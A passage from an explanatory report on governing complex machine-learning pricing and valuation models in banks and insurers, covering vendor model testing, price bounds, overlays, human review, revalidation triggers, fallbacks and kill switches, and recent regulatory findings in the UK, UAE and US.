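- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger data controls and human oversight
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions

If an error could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

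The paper treats capital models more strictly, and suggests allowing complex ones only for some types of risk or setting a tougher output floor. A floor limits the harm from a wrong model even if nobody understands the model. Under the Basel III floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach gives. If a bank's models give €60 billion and the standardised approach gives €100 billion, the existing floor raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion. A floor of 85% would raise it to €85 billion.

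### Who judges "clearly better"

The paper does not specify how much better a model has to be, or by which measure. The firm seeking the exception would normally run the comparison, and it could choose a weak benchmark, such as a GLM with no interaction terms. Supervisors may not have the staff to spot this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that authorities will need to train people to understand what firms submit.

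Developers can also mislead themselves by trying many models and picking the best. Suppose they try 20 complex models that are all as good as the simple one, and each comparison has an independent standard error of one percentage point. The best of the 20 will appear about 1.9 points better by chance. To avoid this, the firm should choose the measure and the required margin in advance, have the validator build the simple model, and run the final comparison once on data the developers have never seen. That would settle most disputes about past performance, but not about how the model would perform in a recession that the data don't contain.

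Another objection is that the safeguards also seem to require understanding the model. A model that gives the same wrong answer each time can pass every repeatability test. Without knowing what the model is sensitive to, it is hard to decide which conditions are extreme enough to trip a circuit breaker. A human reviewer who doesn't know why a price is high can only guess whether it should be high.

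This objection is only partly right, because some safeguards require an independent check of the model's output, not an understanding of the model. The bank can compare the knock-out network with the slow method every night and switch the network off if their results diverge. An insurer has no such check on a premium model until claims arrive, so the exception is easier to justify for surrogates than for models that set the prices customers pay.

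### Testing a vendor's model without its code

If a vendor lets a bank run cases through its model but won't reveal the code, the bank can still test a good deal. For a house-price model, it could:

1. Compare estimates with sales that took place after the vendor released that version, so that the vendor can't have trained the model on them.
2. Change inputs in realistic combinations and see whether the estimates move sensibly.
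3. Compare the estimates with those of a simple in-house model or another vendor.
4. Enter extreme or faulty data, such as a floor area of zero, and see whether the system rejects it.
5. Run the same 1,000 houses every week with identical inputs and valuation date. If the average estimate moves by 3%, the vendor has changed the model.

These tests can't show whether the training data were representative or whether the next version will behave the same way, so the bank needs information from the vendor.

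Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank might not get a vendor's code, data or method, but they still apply the same principles to the vendor's model. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. The bank or an outside party validates the model, and the bank continues to monitor it and compares its outputs with outcomes. The bank documents and justifies any changes it makes to suit its own business.

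The agencies do not say what a bank should do if the vendor refuses to describe its development data. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2011 guidance said that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when information was missing, and Japan's principles similarly allow validators to use the best information available.

The CBUAE is much stricter. If a bank does not fully understand a methodology it has acquired from a third party, the methodology "must not be considered fit for purpose". The vendor can't validate its own method. A bank may use a model the vendor calibrated on outside data only if the bank can't collect enough data of its own, or temporarily while it collects that data. If a bank's staff lack the skills to manage a complex model, the bank should simplify or replace it.

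The rulebook doesn't define "fully understood". On a narrow reading, a bank understands the methodology if it knows the network's inputs, structure, training data and training procedure, even though nobody can trace how the network reaches a particular value. A broader reading that required such tracing would rule out every deep network from a vendor. The narrow reading seems more workable, because the sentence refers to the methodology, not each output. It would also help banks negotiate, since a vendor that keeps its method secret could not sell to them.

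The strict rule works well when the vendor chooses to withhold the missing information, but less well when the vendor doesn't understand the network's outputs either. The bank would then have to reject the product even if it had tested it thoroughly, although it could build an equally opaque network itself. However, the CBUAE wants every model, including those built in-house, to produce results that people can explain and that make economic sense.

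In February 2026 the CBUAE (2026) also announced a guidance note on consumer protection and the responsible use of AI. Law firm Pinsent Masons' article *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes the note's principles as non-binding, while the 2022 standards use "must" for mandatory requirements.

A bank has the most influence over a model vendor before it signs the contract, wherever the bank is based. It should ask for advance notice of changes, continued access to the previous version, a description of the training data, and enough test runs to repeat its validation. It also needs a plan for what happens if the vendor goes out of business.

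### Price bounds, reserves and overlays

Some limits on a price come from logic alone. A knock-out option can't be worth less than zero or more than the same option without a barrier. If the ordinary option is worth €7.97 and the network values the knock-out version at €8.20, the system should reject the value and run the slow method. This check doesn't catch errors within the limits, such as a value of €6 when the correct one is €5.

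A firm can set a tighter bound by tying prices to those of a simpler model. For example, an insurer could keep boosted-tree premiums within 15% of the GLM's, so that a customer with a GLM premium of £500 pays between £425 and £575. The bound also blocks some correct prices, such as £600 for a driver whose risk the GLM underestimates. The insurer should record how often the bound changes a quote. If it changes 30% of them, the insurer is getting much less from the trees than it would expect from their test scores.

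A reserve is money the firm sets aside in case the model is wrong, whereas an overlay changes the model's output. In a bank's accounts, fair value may include an adjustment for model uncertainty only if a buyer would make one. The bank has to reflect any further caution in its capital, for example through the prudent valuation deduction.

Overlays are quick to apply but often too blunt. Suppose an insurer's claims costs rise by 12%, and it multiplies every expected cost by 1.12 until it can rebuild the model. The total is now right. But if electric cars accounted for 20% of the old costs and became 60% more expensive to repair, they caused the whole increase. Other drivers now pay 12% too much for expected claims, and electric-car drivers pay 30% too little.

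An overlay can also remove the pressure to fix the model. The CBUAE therefore requires every temporary fix to have an expiry date. For a high-severity finding, banks must apply a temporary fix immediately and aim to resolve the underlying fault within six months, and within 12 months at most. If the fault remains after six months, the bank must report it to its board and to the central bank. Under the CBUAE's standard, banks should fix defects in pricing models within weeks.

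### Human review and its limits

An insurer that issues 10,000 quotes a day would need 48 people to review them all, if each review took two minutes and each person worked seven hours a day. It can realistically review only a small share, such as the quotes that differ most from the GLM. Reviewers will then miss any error that the machine-learning model shares with the GLM.

Reviewers may also defer to the model, especially if it is usually right. Asking for their own estimate before they see the model's price makes this less likely. The firm can measure how well review works by adding known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, they miss about 40% of such errors, and the firm should not rely on review as its main protection.

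The opposite risk is that staff override correct prices for bad reasons. The CBUAE requires a bank to limit the size and frequency of overrides, record the reason for each one, and have the risk department review a business line's overrides before they take effect. A bank must not ignore an approved model's output because it is commercially inconvenient. If staff override a model often and by large amounts, the bank must recalibrate or replace it. A bank should also compare overridden values with later trades to see whether the overrides improved accuracy.

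*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board doubt that a person in the loop is the right test of control, and consider overall accountability more important. This seems right for pricing, because one manager with the authority to restrict the model and responsibility for the results can do more than dozens of reviewers who see one quote at a time.

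### Triggers for revalidation and how often to check them

A trigger is a measurable limit that leads to a set action, such as a new validation. The PRA reported in October 2025 that firms often based how frequently they monitored a model on its tier, but that their policies broadly lacked numerical limits. Without a number agreed in advance, a model can stay in use while people argue about whether its performance is bad enough to act on.

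The PRA also said that AI models were monitored too rarely, and that a check every six months may not be enough for a model that recalibrates itself. Suppose a model recalibrates every night and each change raises its values by 0.05%. After 125 trading days, or about six months, the values are 6.4% higher. A control that compares each version with the previous one would measure only 0.05% each time and never raise an alarm. The bank should instead keep a copy of the validated version and compare each new version with that. The PRA similarly recommends tracking how small changes add up.

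The PRA presented these views for discussion to 21 firms at two meetings, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). They covered AI models in general rather than pricing. The slides also attribute declining performance to poor testing during development, which is too strong because a well-tested model can still perform worse when the market changes.

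The CBUAE lets banks go up to a year between monitoring exercises for their more important valuation models, which is twice the interval the PRA questioned. But the CBUAE wants banks to check calibration and market data more often, and to review all modelling decisions after exceptional volatility.

More frequent checks help only if there is new evidence. An insurer with 10,000 policies and an annual claim frequency of 8% gets about 67 claims a month. It needs six months to collect 400 claims, enough to reduce the chance error in the count to 5%. Until then, it can watch for other signs, such as a change in the types of customer who accept its quotes or a growing gap between the model and the GLM. These signs don't prove that prices are wrong, but they can justify a closer look.

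Triggers also produce false alarms. If an insurer checks one segment every week and acts when claims exceed predictions by two standard errors, chance alone will set off the trigger about once a year (2.3% × 52 = 1.2). With 20 segments, false alarms will occur about twice a month. The insurer could set a higher threshold for shutting the model down automatically and a lower one for investigating.

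### Fallback models and shutdown

The PRA warns that an AI model's performance may decline so abruptly that a firm has little time to fix it. It suggests that firms consider approving fallback or challenger models in advance and, in extreme cases, having kill switches, which turn a model off immediately.

A kill switch is of limited use without a fallback, because a bank that stops offering new trades still has to value the ones it holds, and an insurer that stops quoting to new customers still has to price renewals for existing ones.

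The usual fallbacks are the previous version, a simpler model or the slow method. The CBUAE requires banks to archive old models so that they can return to them, and to write a plan for reversing each new implementation. The previous version is often the easiest to restore, but it may have the same fault if the developers trained it on the same data. The bank should validate its chosen fallback, keep the fallback's data up to date and practise the switch at least once a year. It should also decide who can order the switch, including at night, and not leave that decision to the desk alone.

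Many banks may not be ready for this. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, cites a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks and so benefits from such findings. The 72% figure is also about AI models generally, so it is only weak evidence about pricing models.

### A network that breaches its trigger

Suppose the committee approves the knock-out network with the limits in its file. Every night, the bank uses the slow method to revalue 500 positions, which takes about eight minutes on its own 64 processors. It draws larger positions more often, in proportion to their value, so the average percentage error in the sample estimates the error for the whole €400 million book. The triggers are:

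- **Amber:** an average error above 0.10% (€400,000). The validator investigates.
- **Red:** an average error above 0.25% (€1 million) on two nights in a row, or above 0.50% (€2 million) on one night. The bank switches to the fallback.

The market then becomes much more volatile. For simplicity, the network's value for the book stays at €400 million:

| Trading day | Volatility | Average error | Overvaluation | Action |
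|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.01% | €40,000 | None |
| 11 | 35% | 0.06% | €240,000 | None |
| 16 | 46% | 0.14% | €560,000 | Amber: validator investigates |
| 18 | 53% | 0.27% | €1,080,000 | First night above the red limit |
| **19** | **56%** | **0.31%** | **€1,240,000** | **Red: bank switches to the fallback** |

On day 16, the errors on individual positions have a standard deviation of 1.5%, so the average error across 500 positions has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The 0.14% average error could still be due to chance. The validator increases the sample to 2,000 positions, which halves the standard error, and by day 18 the average error is clearly real.

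The bank waits for a second night because a single bad result could come from faulty market data. In the meantime, it uses an overlay to subtract €1.08 million from the book's reported value. This roughly corrects the total but not the traders' hedges, which still rely on the network's sensitivities.

On day 19, the bank starts the 320 rented processors, which revalue the whole book in 5.2 hours. The slow method gives €398.8 million, which is €1.24 million below the network's figure. The overlay already covered €1.08 million of this difference, so reported profit falls by another €160,000.

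The validator traces about €1 million of the error to options with less than three months left and a share price close to the barrier. These make up only 8% of the book, or €32 million, and the network overvalues them by about 3%. The training data contained few such options at high volatility. Volatility never went above the approved limit of 60%, so the limits in the file would not have prevented the network's use, and only the comparison with the slow method revealed the problem.

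The developers add 200,000 training cases of this kind and retrain the network. The validator tests the retrained network on new cases, concentrating on options near the barrier, and runs it alongside the slow method for ten days before the committee approves it again. Until then, the desk has no 15-minute updates and should take on fewer new trades. If the bank had checked the network every six months, it would have seen an error of €40,000 on day 1 and might not have looked again until about day 126.

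These triggers can't detect a fault in the slow method itself, so the bank still needs to compare its values with actual trades and other dealers' prices.

### Supervisory findings and penalties in 2025 and 2026

Bank supervisors usually deal with weak models through confidential findings, so a lack of published penalties is poor evidence that banks' pricing models are sound. The PRA named no firms in its October 2025 findings on missing numerical limits and inventories that contradicted tiering policies. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervisory work.

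In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in a case that involved the terms customers received. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair outcomes. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. The meaning of that input is easy to explain, so the alleged failure was in outcome testing rather than explainability.

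In the US, bank examiners now have less room to act on poor documentation alone. SR 26-2 allows supervisory action over unsafe or unsound practices, which a rule from the OCC and the FDIC has defined since 2 November 2026. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), such a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have caused serious harm, be likely to materially harm the bank's finances if it continues, or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) says the rule will make examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

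A €1.24 million error from the knock-out network would probably not meet this definition at a large bank, even if the bank had no documentation for the network. The same untested network would meet it if it valued a €20 billion book. The rule makes it easier for examiners to ignore trivial paperwork, but banks often discover from good records that a small problem has grown.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). State examiners may still ask for the file. Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.
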